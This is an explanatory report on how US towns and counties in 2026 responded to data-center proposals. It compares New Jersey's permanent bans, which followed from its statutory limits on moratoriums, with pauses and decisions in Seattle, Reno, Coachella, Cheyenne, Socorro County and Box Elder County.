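Monroe, Millville and Andover in New Jersey banned data centers in the spring of 2026 without pausing them first. Pierce Township, Ohio, by contrast, paused data centers for nine months before its trustees decided to write a ban. Most pauses elsewhere halt development while officials write new rules, which a New Jersey statute forbids municipalities to do. The statute only partly explains the bans, because New Jersey towns can also allow data centers under strict conditions. Monroe and Andover had both recently voted to allow them, but changed course after residents objected.

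### What the three towns adopted

This Monroe Township is the one in Gloucester County, in southern New Jersey, not the one in Middlesex County. The developer Hexa Builders bought about 170 acres of farmland there in 2022 for $5 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The township had planned for warehouses on the site, and in March 2025 it added data centers to the permitted uses. In January 2026 the planning board approved two warehouses totaling about 1.6 million square feet. Residents feared one of them would become a data center, according to CBS News' *Monroe Township, New Jersey, bans data centers after concern from residents*.

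The council first tried to regulate data centers. It asked the planning board for standards on noise, emissions and water use, and put a draft on its March 11 agenda but then withdrew it, according to *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, a law firm's client alert (McKillop, 2026). On April 8, the council introduced a township-wide ban. Hexa applied the same day to convert one of its warehouses. The council adopted the ban on April 22, along with an ordinance that removed data centers from the uses allowed on Hexa's site, and both took effect on May 13.

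The Township of Monroe's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) defines a data center as any facility "used primarily for the storage, management, and processing" of data, with no minimum size. It exempts server rooms that support a building's main use, such as a hospital or school, up to 2 percent of the floor area or 2,000 square feet, whichever is smaller. It has no exemption for existing data centers, although New Jersey law generally lets a use continue if it predates a zoning change.

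The Board of Commissioners of Millville, a city in Cumberland County, passed its ban on May 19. A1 Data had been promoting a 66-acre campus there on a website but never submitted a plan, according to the radio station WOBM. *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history* (Carmona, 2026) put the project at 2.6 million square feet and 1.4 GW. Both numbers are doubtful. The website advertised up to 2.9 million square feet, and WOBM gives 2.6 million as the size of a different data center, in neighboring Vineland. *Data center of 2.6M square feet blocked by Millville ban* (Inaganti and Walsh, 2026) attributed the power figure to a social media post by campaigners. By Bommarito's figures for large data centers, a building of 2.6 million square feet would draw 520 to 1,040 MW.

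Millville's ordinance also defines warehouses, fulfillment centers and telecommunications facilities, so that a developer cannot build a data center under one of those names. Carmona describes a complete ban, while The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a ban on large-scale data centers, so the ordinance may allow small ones.

Andover Township, in Sussex County in northwestern New Jersey, is separate from neighboring Andover Borough. Its governing committee passed an ordinance in September 2025 that allowed data centers, Government Technology reported. National Land Developers had wanted to build one on a former airport since 2022. A committee meeting on May 7, 2026, ended in a clash between residents and police. Five days later the committee introduced Ordinance 2026-13, which repealed the 2025 ordinance and prohibited data centers in every zone. The committee adopted it unanimously on May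 28, according to the Township Journal, whose account mentions no exemption for small facilities.

### Why they did not pause

Section 90 of New Jersey's Municipal Land Use Law (N.J.S.A. 40:55D-90) bars towns from prohibiting development "in order to prepare a master plan and development regulations". It also bars interim zoning ordinances and moratoriums on development applications unless a qualified health professional's written opinion demonstrates "a clear imminent danger to the health of the inhabitants". Even then, they can last no more than six months (New Jersey Statutes' *Moratoriums; interim zoning* (2026)).

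Almost every local pause described so far would be illegal under that section. Charlotte stopped taking applications so it could study data centers and write standards, a purpose the section's first sentence prohibits. Baltimore's pause is a one-year interim zoning ordinance.

New Jersey's courts have enforced the health requirement. In *N.J. Shore Builders v. Mayor* (1989), a Superior Court judge struck down a moratorium in Middletown Township because the health officer's opinion lacked a factual basis. According to a legal treatise quoted by the land-use lawyer Guliet Hirsch, municipalities have "ceased to enact" moratoriums for planning purposes. A town seeking a moratorium on data centers would have to show that they pose an imminent danger, in many cases before anyone has applied to build one.

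A New Jersey town can ban data centers permanently more easily than it can ban them for six months. A permanent ban is an ordinary zoning amendment, which the planning board checks against the town's master plan, and it doesn't require a health opinion as a six-month ban does.

There is little sign, though, that officials in the three towns chose bans for this reason. They publicly cited water, noise, electricity bills and angry residents. The statute does not seem to have deterred other towns. On August 25 Mullica Township, in Atlantic County, introduced a six-month moratorium to give its boards time to study data centers and recommend rules. The township's *Ordinance No. 09-2026* (2026) cites no health professional's opinion and would probably fail in court. ANJEC's *AI Data Centers*, a guide from an association of local environmental commissions, includes a model moratorium alongside its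 model bans.

Campaigners gave towns a ban they could copy. The Pinelands Alliance's *Model Ordinance Data Centers 2026* (2026) leaves blanks for a municipality's name and makes data centers "a non-permitted use in all zones". Andover's ordinance uses similar wording. In Monroe, a law student who volunteered for the Alliance worked on the ban with council member John Valentine, according to Follow South Jersey's *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (2026). Ben Dziobek, founder of the Climate Revolution Action Network, said that once one town passes a ban, a neighbor "will grab the exact ordinance and pass it" (quoted in Hayes (2026), *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*).

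The statute explains why New Jersey has few moratoriums, but not why Monroe dropped its draft standards, which it could lawfully have adopted. Jim Maley, Hexa's lawyer and an official in the borough of Collingswood, said he would rather see a six-month wait than "a ban of reaction", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Monroe probably could not have imposed that wait on Hexa.

### How a developer can attack a ban

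Even with a ban in place, a developer can ask the local zoning board for a use variance, which is permission to build something the code prohibits. The developer must show special reasons for the project and that it would not substantially harm the public or the zoning plan. Five of the board's seven members must agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Cherry Hill's ban still allows developers to seek a use variance, though it is the hardest kind of variance to get.

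Monroe's ordinance makes it a violation even to apply for approval of a data center. That seems to conflict with the right under state law to seek a variance, and McKillop warns that penalizing applicants invites lawsuits.

A developer can instead ask a court to void the ban as arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. Courts start by presuming that a zoning ordinance is valid, and New Jersey towns do not have to make room for every industry. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Borough of Cresskill* (1949), the state Supreme Court let a small residential borough exclude heavy industry entirely, partly because there was suitable land elsewhere in the region. That argument weakens as more of a town's neighbors adopt the same ban.

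National Land Developers made this kind of challenge when it sued Andover on July 10. The company says the township introduced and adopted the ban in only 16 days, when the land use board's review alone usually takes 30 to 45. It also says the board contradicted its earlier findings on ordinances that allowed data centers when it found the ban consistent with the master plan. The second point looks stronger, because a quick review can still be proper, but the board will have to explain what changed besides public sentiment. *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) quotes Mayor Tom Walsh as saying the township felt "very good about our position".

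The third possibility is for a developer to claim that it applied before the ban. Under New Jersey's time-of-application rule (N.J.S.A. 40:55D-10.5), a town generally has to judge a project by the regulations in force when the developer applied. Cherry Hill officials acted early with this in mind. "By the time an application is submitted, legally it might be too late," one of them said.

Hexa submitted its data center application two weeks before Monroe adopted the ban. But the rule protects an application from later zoning changes only if it includes everything the town requires, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (2018). On May 12, the day before the ban took effect, Monroe's planning board declared Hexa's application incomplete, which some press reports call a denial. The land is in the Pinelands, a protected region where a developer needs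 a certificate from the regional commission before a local board can treat an application as complete. Hexa had not obtained a new certificate and says its earlier warehouse application made one unnecessary. If a court disagrees, several of Hexa's claims will probably fail.

### Hexa's $300 million claim

Hexa sued Monroe on June 5 in a 20-count complaint seeking more than $300 million for the loss of the data center project. That is 60 times what Hexa reportedly paid for the land, and the company had no tenant for the building, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that supports the township.

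Hexa argues that Monroe denied it equal protection by treating data centers differently from warehouses and other large facilities. The township answers that data centers have distinct power and cooling demands. Hexa also argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, calling data centers "a medium of expression." The First Amendment claim seems weak because the ordinance restricts a type of building, regardless of what data its computers handle.

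The township moved the case to federal court on July 6 and asked on July 28 for permission to seek its dismissal. Hexa then asked to send most of its state-law claims back to state court (McKillop, 2026, in *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads*). The free-speech claim was still pending on November 10, when Tech Justice Law and other groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, filed a brief against it.

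McKillop sees the same weakness in the Monroe and Andover bans. Each town developed standards for data centers, then abandoned them for a ban after public opposition. Millville's ban is probably safer because the city had made no promises to a developer and its planning board found the ban consistent with the master plan by a vote of 8–1. Citizen Portal, which publishes automated summaries of public meetings, reported the vote.

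### Is a permanent ban worth it?

Andover gave up the most potential revenue. Walsh said the data center could have paid the township $5 million a year for 30 years in place of property taxes, or $150 million in total, but that he was "not about to tear the town apart over money".

Kenilworth, in Union County, decided differently. The AI cloud company CoreWeave bought a large campus there that the drug company Merck had left, and planned to build a data center of about 400,000 square feet. Mayor Linda Karlovitch defended the project as a way to replace the tax revenue lost when Merck left. She also pointed out that the site already had its own substation and that the cooling system would recirculate its water, but many residents were not persuaded.

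Jersey City also gave economic reasons for the ban it introduced on July 15, arguing that data centers would take up some of its last industrial land and employ few people (Jersey City (2026)).

A ban also doesn't prevent data centers in neighboring towns, and it may push projects there. Vineland, which borders Millville, approved the second phase of a 300 MW data center in August, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. Millville's ban didn't displace that project, since construction was well under way before Millville voted. But Millville's residents will still live near a very large data center, and Vineland will collect the local taxes.

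A local ban, like Baltimore's pause, can do little about electricity prices. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Hayes that most of the price effects in New Jersey come from other states.

A later council can repeal a ban, as Millville's solicitor reminded the commissioners. The mayor of Harrison Township, which also passed a ban in the spring, said the township could revisit it if someone resolved its concerns about data centers (South Jersey Media's *Too many unknowns*). Still, a developer has to persuade a council to lift a ban but can often wait out a moratorium.

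### The bans that followed

Pemberton Township had passed what the Pinelands Alliance calls the state's first ban on February 20. After Andover's vote, bans spread quickly:

- **June:** Medford's council voted unanimously, although nobody had applied to build there (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medford bans data centers within town limits amid public debate about AI* (2026)).
- **July:** Mansfield and Chesterfield passed bans, followed by Cherry Hill on July 27.
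- **August:** Bayonne voted unanimously on August 12, and Jersey City on August 19. Jersey City's ban covers its industrial zones, where the code had allowed data centers (6sqft's *Jersey City bans data centers on industrial land* (2026)). Jackson voted 4–1 later in the month (Vosseller (2026), in *Jackson Votes To Ban Data Centers*).

Nobody seems to have kept a reliable count. Press reports described Jersey City as the 34th municipality to pass a ban and Jackson as the 38th. Less than a week after Jackson's vote was reported, activists counted 93, about a sixth of the state's 564 municipalities. Dziobek said he had found many more bans once he researched properly. On the same day, the Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026) counted 109 "municipal actions", a looser category.

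Many of these towns gave up little by banning data centers. Asbury Park's mayor said the decision was "easy" because the city covers 1.4 square miles and has nowhere to put one. The councilman who introduced Jackson's ban said nobody had been looking to build a data center there, and he opposed a statewide moratorium because another community might want one.

In September, Middletown Township, which had lost the 1989 moratorium case, introduced an ordinance to ban data centers in every zoning district. Public Record NJ's *Middletown Township Introduces Ordinance to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported that the final vote was due later that month.

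## Seattle, Reno, Coachella and Cheyenne

Statutes in Washington and California let a council freeze development before it studies the problem and writes rules, which New Jersey forbids. Seattle and Coachella both did this in June 2026, and Reno, Nevada, adopted a long pause that month. Cheyenne, Wyoming, had far more projects on the way than any of them, but its council rejected a pause.

| City | Main vote | Measure | Outcome |
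|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | June 9, 9–0 | One-year pause on large data centers | Runs to June 2027, renewable |
| Reno | June 1, 6–1 | Pause on applications for all new data centers | Runs to August 31, 2027, or until new rules |
| Coachella | June 4, unanimous | 45-day pause, extended on July 8 | Permanent ban adopted August 26 |
| Cheyenne | May 26, 8–1 against | 12-month pause | Rejected |

### How 369 MW reached Seattle

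Seattle owns its electric utility, Seattle City Light, and developers approached the utility before they applied for any permits. Kim's April Seattle Times story, *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*, reported that four companies had asked City Light about building five data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. The utility would not name the companies or the sites because it had signed nondisclosure agreements. The Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) gives the same figures.

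The 369 MW figure is about a third of what the city uses on an average day, but it assumes that the companies would build all five projects and run them at full power. The companies had only made inquiries, and Andy Strong, a senior City Light official, said it was "still somewhat speculation" whether they would become customers. Two soon dropped out. *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that only Equinix and Prologis were still considering projects by late May. They had three sites, two in Seattle's SoDo district and one in neighboring Tukwila, where Seattle's zoning doesn't apply. The figure was therefore already too high when the council repeated it in June.

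Seattle residents sent more than 98,000 emails before the vote. More than 50 people testified on the day of the vote, and none spoke in favor of data centers, according to GeekWire's *This is Seattle’s position on AI*. Some speakers worked for Amazon.

### What Seattle paused

Council members introduced the bill on May 19, and a committee approved it on June 3. The council passed it on June 9, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on June 11 (Seattle City Council, *Ordinance 127447*, 2026). It took effect immediately.

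The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) stops the city from accepting, processing or approving applications for data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit used to rate electrical equipment. A data center's capacity in MVA is usually close to its capacity in megawatts. The ordinance also requires permit staff to ask applicants for their capacity in MVA, which gives Seattle at least a declared figure to check. Durham County's commissioners had doubted that they could check a data center's power use.

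Existing data centers can still add up to 20 MVA each. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the main sponsor, wanted to protect the smaller facilities that process data for 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer research. According to Kim, Seattle's 30 or so existing data centers draw a combined total of roughly 40 MW. If every one used its full allowance, they could add 600 MVA, much more than the five projects that had alarmed people, though few of the buildings probably have room for that.

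The pause lasts 365 days because of the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023). A city or county can impose a moratorium for up to six months, or for up to a year if it has a work plan for studies that need the extra time. It can hold the public hearing up to 60 days after the vote. It can renew the moratorium for six months at a time if it holds a hearing and makes findings of fact before each renewal. The statute doesn't limit the number of renewals.

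The work plan attached to Seattle's moratorium required City Light's proposal on electricity by July 1 and the water utility's by October 30. The construction department has to send the council zoning legislation by January 2027, and the council expects to act on it by March, about three months before the moratorium expires. KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026) reported that residents pressed for a permanent ban at the required hearing on July 15.

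Developers proposed two Seattle data centers before the vote on the moratorium. Eleven days before the vote, Digital Realty, a Texas company, filed plans to replace a former Bed Bath & Beyond store downtown with a six-story building. Four of the floors would hold a data center, according to GeekWire's *Data center operator reveals plans for downtown Seattle facility*. In June it was unclear whether the moratorium would stop the project. By October it was clear that Digital Realty could continue, and so could the developer of a nine-story data center in SoDo (Krieg (2026), in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*). Together the two would add nearly 100 MW of peak electricity demand in a city that averages 1,100 MW. Permit officials can still ask for more environmental review of the downtown building, and the climate group 350 Seattle has been urging them to.

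The Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) dismissed the vote as "symbolic politics" with real costs. The vote was partly symbolic, since neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs data centers inside the city and the pause mostly affects developers who rent space to others. But it could also block actual projects, as three were still under discussion when the council took up the bill.

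### What owning the utility adds

Seattle's council approves City Light's rates, and in July it adopted a policy for large data centers as part of its rate ordinance. Baltimore's council, by contrast, could not make data centers pay for their own power lines because a state commission sets the local utility's rates.

City Light had reasons to worry about new demand. Its hydroelectric dams often produced more power than Seattle needed, but in recent dry years the utility has had to buy electricity on the wholesale market, which helped push up rates. It also expects to need almost twice its present maximum generation by 2033, as people switch to electric cars and heating. Connecting large customers also takes staff away from everyone else, because "we only have so many engineers," as Strong told Kim.

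The policy applies to any data center that asks for 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) describes four requirements:

- The data center pays a higher rate, based on what it costs to buy and deliver the extra power.
- It signs an agreement to cover the full cost of the infrastructure it needs, for the life of the contract.
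- It waits in a queue until the power supply and equipment are in place.
- It invests in conservation and cuts its use when demand peaks.

The special rate matters because new power usually costs more than power from old dams. Suppose, for illustration, that City Light's existing power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and new power costs $90. A 50 MW data center running all year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. If it paid the same average rate as everyone else, the other customers' combined bills would rise by about $17 million a year. Under the new policy, the data center would pay $90 per megawatt-hour instead.

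This is a little softer than Strong expected in April, when he said data centers would probably have to find their own power outside the city's supply. Household bills will still rise. Seattle City Light told customers that the same ordinance raises rates by 9.5 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to pay for infrastructure and growing demand.

Still, the policy fills two gaps in the moratorium. A new 15 MVA data center, or a large expansion of an old one, escapes the pause but has to accept City Light's terms. The policy also applies outside the city limits, wherever City Light supplies power. This includes parts of Tukwila, which permits data centers in seven of its zoning districts, according to MRSC's *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?*. (Burien and Renton, which City Light also partly serves, have passed moratoriums of their own.)

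Although City Light is publicly owned, residents learned of the inquiries from a newspaper, and the nondisclosure agreements kept the sites secret even after that. City Light's comparisons with household use are unreliable. It equates 10 MVA with 2,000 homes, but the council's figure of 300,000 homes for 369 MW implies about 8,000.

### Reno's pause and the data centers around it

On April 22, the Reno city council began amending the city's development code to regulate data centers, and in mid-May it voted 6–1 to pause applications. 2 News reported that the pause lasted only until June 13, so the council met again on June 1 to replace it.

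Reno city staff recommended ending the moratorium on December 31, 2026. During a nine-hour meeting, Councilmember Devon Reese moved to extend it to August 31, 2027, saying that government is "very bad at moving quickly", according to KUNR's *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium into 2027* (2026). The council approved the later date 6–1. The moratorium will end sooner if the city adopts adequate regulations, which staff are drafting with the regional planning agency.

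According to the City of Reno's *Data Center Text Amendment and Moratorium*, every new data center in Reno already needed a conditional use permit, and the city has stopped taking data center applications for those permits. Like Lowell Township, Reno could already refuse a project, so the moratorium mainly gives it time to write standards.

Water was one of the main arguments for the pause. Reno is in a desert and takes most of its supply from the Truckee River, which ends in Pyramid Lake, on a Paiute reservation. Environmental groups and Indigenous water protectors pressed the council hard. How much water a data center would use depends on how the operator cools it, so a rule on cooling could address much of that concern. Councilmember Naomi Duerr wanted the regulations to cover more than "two things, water and power".

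The pause doesn't affect most of the data center industry around Reno. Young's *Reno extends moratorium on new data centers through August 2027* reports that it exempts data centers that are operating or under construction. Oppidan was building one on North Virginia Street in May. The Keystone Data Center was also under construction, in a highly visible part of the city, and several speakers complained about it. Companies are also building at the Tahoe Reno Industrial Center, about 15 miles east of downtown in another county, where Reno's council has no authority. Pausing applications in the city can therefore do only a little to address concerns about the region's water and power.

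Some residents suspected the pause was an election tactic. Two council members were running in a nine-way mayoral primary the following week, according to *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium, promises effort is not political* (Solis, 2026). One of them, Kathleen Taylor, cast the only vote against the pause.

### Coachella goes from 45 days to a permanent ban

Coachella, a farming city in the California desert, passed its moratorium in response to one project, the Coachella Valley Technology Campus, where Stronghold Power Systems wanted to build six data centers. MyNewsLA reports that the site covers at least 240 acres of farmland, while AI Coachella Valley's *Coachella Halts Stronghold Data Center Project, Passes 45-Day Moratorium* (2026) says it covers more than 400.

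Coachella had also been considering owning a utility. Under an agreement it signed in February 2026, the campus would have been the financial anchor for a future city-run power agency. Seattle, by contrast, already has a utility and wants to protect the customers who paid for it from data centers.

After weeks of protests, the council held a special meeting on June 4 and unanimously imposed a 45-day moratorium, ended the agreement with Stronghold and told staff to draft a permanent ban. PS Tribune (2026) reported that city officials acknowledged ending the agreement would very likely lead to a lawsuit at taxpayers' expense. Mayor Frank Figueroa said residents had promised to stand by the council if it ended the agreement.

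The 45 days come from section 65858 of California's Government Code, which lets a city pass a moratorium as an urgency ordinance. The ordinance takes effect immediately but needs a four-fifths vote, so two dissenters can block it on a five-member council. The council must also find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. Coachella put that finding in the opening section of its *Urgency Ordinance No. 1229*.

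A council can extend the moratorium twice, again by four-fifths votes. The first extension adds 10 months and 15 days, which brings the total to one year, and the second adds another year. Before an extension, the city must report on what it has done about the problem. Coachella's report was due within 35 days, according to Bogard and Guiboa's *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development*. Starting a moratorium is therefore harder for a council in California than in Washington, and California also sets a firm limit of two years.

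On July 8, Coachella extended its moratorium for the first time, until June 4, 2027 (NBC Palm Springs (2026)). The council approved the permanent ban on first reading on August 12 and finalized it two weeks later. Under the schedule in NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Unanimously Approves First Reading of Data Center Ban* (2026), the ban would have taken effect in late September.

Coachella's ban exempts server rooms and other equipment tied to another approved use. Some residents wanted tighter wording to keep developers from using the exemption to build a data center. The ban also allows some small data centers for purposes such as storage and telecommunications, according to KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* (2026). The council was then considering whether to put the ban to voters, as Monterey Park had done in June.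 A ban approved by voters is usually harder for a later council to undo.

Moving quickly to a ban also reduced the risk of a lawsuit like the one against Imperial County, because an ordinary zoning ban doesn't require a finding of immediate threat. But the ban wouldn't protect the city from a claim by Stronghold over the canceled agreement.

The City of Coachella's slides for the June meeting showed a different plan, in which the council would study data centers, adopt zoning standards for them and then lift the moratorium. Figueroa asked for a ban before any of that study had started. Nearby Indio, Desert Hot Springs, Palm Springs and Imperial County adopted urgency moratoriums but not bans.

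### Cheyenne says no

Cheyenne already has more than a dozen data centers, and estimates of how many more might be built range from 40 to 70, according to WyoFile's *Cheyenne rejects moratorium on data centers*. Many of those were only under discussion. In May, Councilman Mark Moody proposed a 12-month pause on new data centers and called the push for it bipartisan. The pause would have exempted existing data centers and any under construction.

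Cheyenne Mayor Patrick Collins opposed the proposed 12-month moratorium from the start. "An outright moratorium or a ban, that's not our way," he said (quoted in Jean (2026), *Cheyenne Residents Push For 12-Month Moratorium On Data Centers*). At least one council member also doubted that a moratorium would be legal. A committee heard both sides on May 18 and made no recommendation.

The full council rejected the pause on May 26, after about five hours of comment from more than 50 residents. Wyoming Public Media's *No pause on data centers for Cheyenne* (2026) and a local radio station both report the vote as 8–1, with only Moody supporting the pause. *Full Speed Ahead For Cheyenne Data Centers As Council Rejects Moratorium* (Meadows, 2026) reports it as 9–1, which may include the mayor.

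During the pause, city staff would have studied how data centers affect the environment, electricity rates, the power grid, water use and residents' general welfare. Some councilors said they already had the answers. Heather Madrid, who was running a petition for a pause, said in a statement published by KGAB that another objection was that staff lacked the capacity for such a study. If staff can't study data centers, it matters a lot who supplied the answers the council was relying on.

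The existing operators gave Cheyenne's councilors some basis for confidence. Microsoft has run data centers in Cheyenne for years, and Meta was building in the south of the city when the council voted. The local utility, Black Hills Energy, has had a special tariff for very large customers since 2016, while Seattle was still writing a similar one in 2026.

Cheyenne also had to consider that a year's pause could lose it some growth in tax revenue. In Quincy, a small city in central Washington, data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of the property tax. The tax rate there fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of property value in 2006, before they arrived, to about $0.88 in 2025, according to MRSC's *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*.

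Opponents replied that the questions about water and property values were still unresolved. Michelle Cobb, a resident, told the council that the city needed "a big buffer zone" because developers wanted so much of its open land rezoned. State Representative Daniel Singh, who supported the pause, said the choice was more complicated than being for or against data centers or jobs. The residents' strongest point was probably the number of projects, since experience with a dozen data centers shows little about how the city would supply water and power to 40 more. Madrid said the petition would continue.

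After rejecting the pause, Cheyenne could still delay or reject individual data center projects without stopping the others. In April, the council had postponed until September a decision on annexing about 1,260 acres west of the city for a data center, Tolman reported in *Cheyenne City Council delays annexation for data center until September*.

### Why Cheyenne was different

Neither public opposition nor the number of proposals explains why the cities decided differently. Cheyenne had the most proposals, and its council heard hours of opposition, as the councils in Seattle and Reno did, but it still voted against a moratorium.

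Cheyenne differed most clearly from the other three cities in that large data centers were already an established industry within its borders. Its councilors thought they knew how the buildings affected a city, and companies they had spent years attracting would have taken a pause as a message to go elsewhere. Data centers on this scale were new to Seattle and Coachella. Reno was the most like Cheyenne, with some under construction and many more nearby, but most of that industry was outside the city and would continue regardless, so its council could pause without giving up much.

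The law probably made some difference too. Seattle and Coachella had statutes that set out how to pass a moratorium and how long it could last, while in Cheyenne a colleague warned councilors that a moratorium might not be legal.

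## Two very large rural projects: Socorro County, New Mexico, and Box Elder County, Utah

Developers planned a 10,000-acre data center campus in Socorro County, New Mexico, and a 40,000-acre campus in Box Elder County, Utah. Both counties cover more than 6,000 square miles. Socorro has about 16,500 residents and Box Elder about 65,000. Their commissioners had little to go on except the developers' plans, whereas Cheyenne's councilors could judge new proposals against the dozen data centers already running in their city. In May 2026, Box Elder's commission approved its project, while Socorro's began work on a moratorium.

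### Green Data's plan for Socorro

Jason Bak, chief executive of the Canadian company Green Data, presented the Socorro project at a public meeting of the local electric cooperative in March 2026. In January he had signed a letter of intent with New Mexico Tech, a state university in the town of Socorro, according to *Attendees commandeer New Mexico Tech town hall* (Bowling, 2026). *Proposed data center causes concern within Socorro, New Mexico community* (Salas, 2026) describes a plan for a 2 GW data center and a 10 GW solar array. Green Data would provide the power, tenants would do the computing, and the company might add small nuclear reactors, according to *Green Data Socorro*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map.

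A solar array with five times the data center's power capacity makes sense because desert panels average roughly a quarter of their rated power over day and night. A 10 GW array would therefore supply about 2.5 GW around the clock if the company could store enough energy for the hours of darkness.

The acreage is harder to believe, because a 10 GW solar array would probably need 30,000 acres or more. Fitting it on 10,000 acres would require about 247 watts per square meter. Manufacturers rate panels under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, so these would have to be 25 percent efficient and cover the whole site, including the ground under the data center. Most panels on sale are a little less efficient than that, and solar farms leave wide gaps between rows.

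Bak said the "vast majority" of the water would come from atmospheric water generators, machines that condense moisture out of the air. For comparison, Meta's data center at Los Lunas, also in New Mexico, uses an average of 213.4 acre-feet a year (about 190,000 gallons a day), mostly for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation by the state engineer's office. The university's president, Michael Jackson, was arranging to inspect one of Bak's machines in May and did not yet know whether the technology could work at the scale a large data center needs.

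Green Data had never built a data center. Bowling (2026), in *A Canadian developer's New Mexico data center pitch may be dying*, reported on two earlier proposals by Bak in Illinois that were never built: a solar-powered cryptocurrency mine in Murphysboro and a data center on a former Motorola campus. Murphysboro's mayor, Will Stephens, called Bak's record "all style and no substance". Bak replied that developers pursue many projects and only some work out, and pointed to wind farms he had developed in Ireland and British Columbia. He also said other Green Data executives had built data centers.

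In return, Bak offered $50 million a year in local economic impact once the data center was fully running. He also proposed a solar panel factory with as many as 580 jobs.

### Socorro pauses a project that had already stalled

On May 12, Socorro County's commissioners voted unanimously, and without discussion, to begin considering a moratorium, as Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium*. Leaders of the nearby village of Magdalena had passed a resolution against the project the day before. More than 1,200 county residents had signed a local petition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote on Data Center* (2026). An online petition, which anyone anywhere could sign, had 4,644 signatures by June 1.

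About 200 people came to a town hall at the university on May 19 and spent nearly four hours opposing the project, and Green Data's executives never got to give their presentation. Drought was a major concern, since the Rio Grande nearby had begun to dry up. Paterson's *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico)* also records local concerns that construction could stir up depleted uranium from the university's past weapons tests and that electronic interference could affect the Very Large Array, a major radio observatory about 50 miles west of town. Some speakers cited Project Jupiter, a giant campus under construction in southern New Mexico, as an example to avoid.

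On June 2 Jackson announced that the university and Green Data had agreed not to renew their letter of intent. The main reason was that the project needed a single block of about 16 square miles and the university owned less than half of that, according to New Mexico Tech's *Proposed Data Center Information* (2026). Jackson said the university might reconsider if a similar facility had been operating long enough to provide real data.

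On June 9, Socorro County's commissioners unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers and related infrastructure on unincorporated county land. They also began setting up a committee of experts and residents to recommend rules, according to KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (2026).

Socorro County had no zoning code to revise during the pause. Commission chair Joe Gonzales said this was deliberate, because the county's farmers and ranchers do not want anyone telling them what to do with their property. But he had come to think that staying rural was getting harder without some protections.

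Bak's project had stalled a week before the moratorium, and it is unclear whether the moratorium could have stopped it, because the land belongs to a state university. The same question soon arose in Sierra County, to the south, after Green Data proposed a data center at Spaceport America, a state-owned launch site. Sierra's commissioners passed an 18-month moratorium on July 21. It applied to private land and would not prevent a data center at the spaceport, according to Sierra County Citizen's *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium to thwart data center*, although the commission's chairman said such a project would need the county's approval. The spaceport said it had signed no lease or development agreement with Green Data, Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal*.

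By August, the Socorro project had been withdrawn, according to a presentation to state legislators (Kinney, 2026). In December, state lawmakers were drafting a statewide moratorium for the session that begins in January 2027 and were still working out how long it should last and what rules should follow, according to *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (Gentin and Bates, 2026).

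### The Stratos project

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known for the television show *Shark Tank*, announced the Stratos project in late April 2026. His company O'Leary Digital had formed a joint venture with the developer West GenCo in February, according to Fortune (2026). They planned to spend up to $100 billion on a 40,000-acre campus, according to Nocera's *How to Build a Data Center*. That is 62.5 square miles, more than two and a half times the size of Manhattan. The campus would be in Hansel Valley, an undeveloped area north of the Great Salt Lake, and would partly serve the US military.

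Stratos would generate its electricity on site, starting with natural gas. Its capacity could eventually reach 9 GW, according to KSL's October article *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. All of Utah uses about 4 GW on average. The project's water would come from underground and from existing water rights the developer would buy, including 1,900 acre-feet a year from a ranch.

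The county's three commissioners voted on May 4, within about two weeks of O'Leary's announcement. They had moved the meeting to the fairgrounds to fit the crowd, but opponents would not stop shouting, so the commissioners left the room and finished the meeting online. More than a thousand people chanted "Shame!" as they walked out, according to Truthdig's *A Massive AI Data Center Transforms Rural Utah*. The protesters worried most about water, but also about air quality, wildlife and electricity bills. Commissioner Tyler Vincent said that "everybody has property rights".

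The commissioners passed two resolutions that allowed the project to go ahead under the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that develops land with some connection to the military. MIDA has powers much like a city's inside its project areas, including over land use, so the county's main decision was whether to allow a MIDA project area.

State law also lets MIDA keep a large share of the extra property tax that new development generates and spend it on developing the site. How much the county and its schools would gain depends on their agreements with MIDA and the developer. Officials had approved several of these agreements only "in substantial form", which suggests that details could still change.

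### What the protests changed

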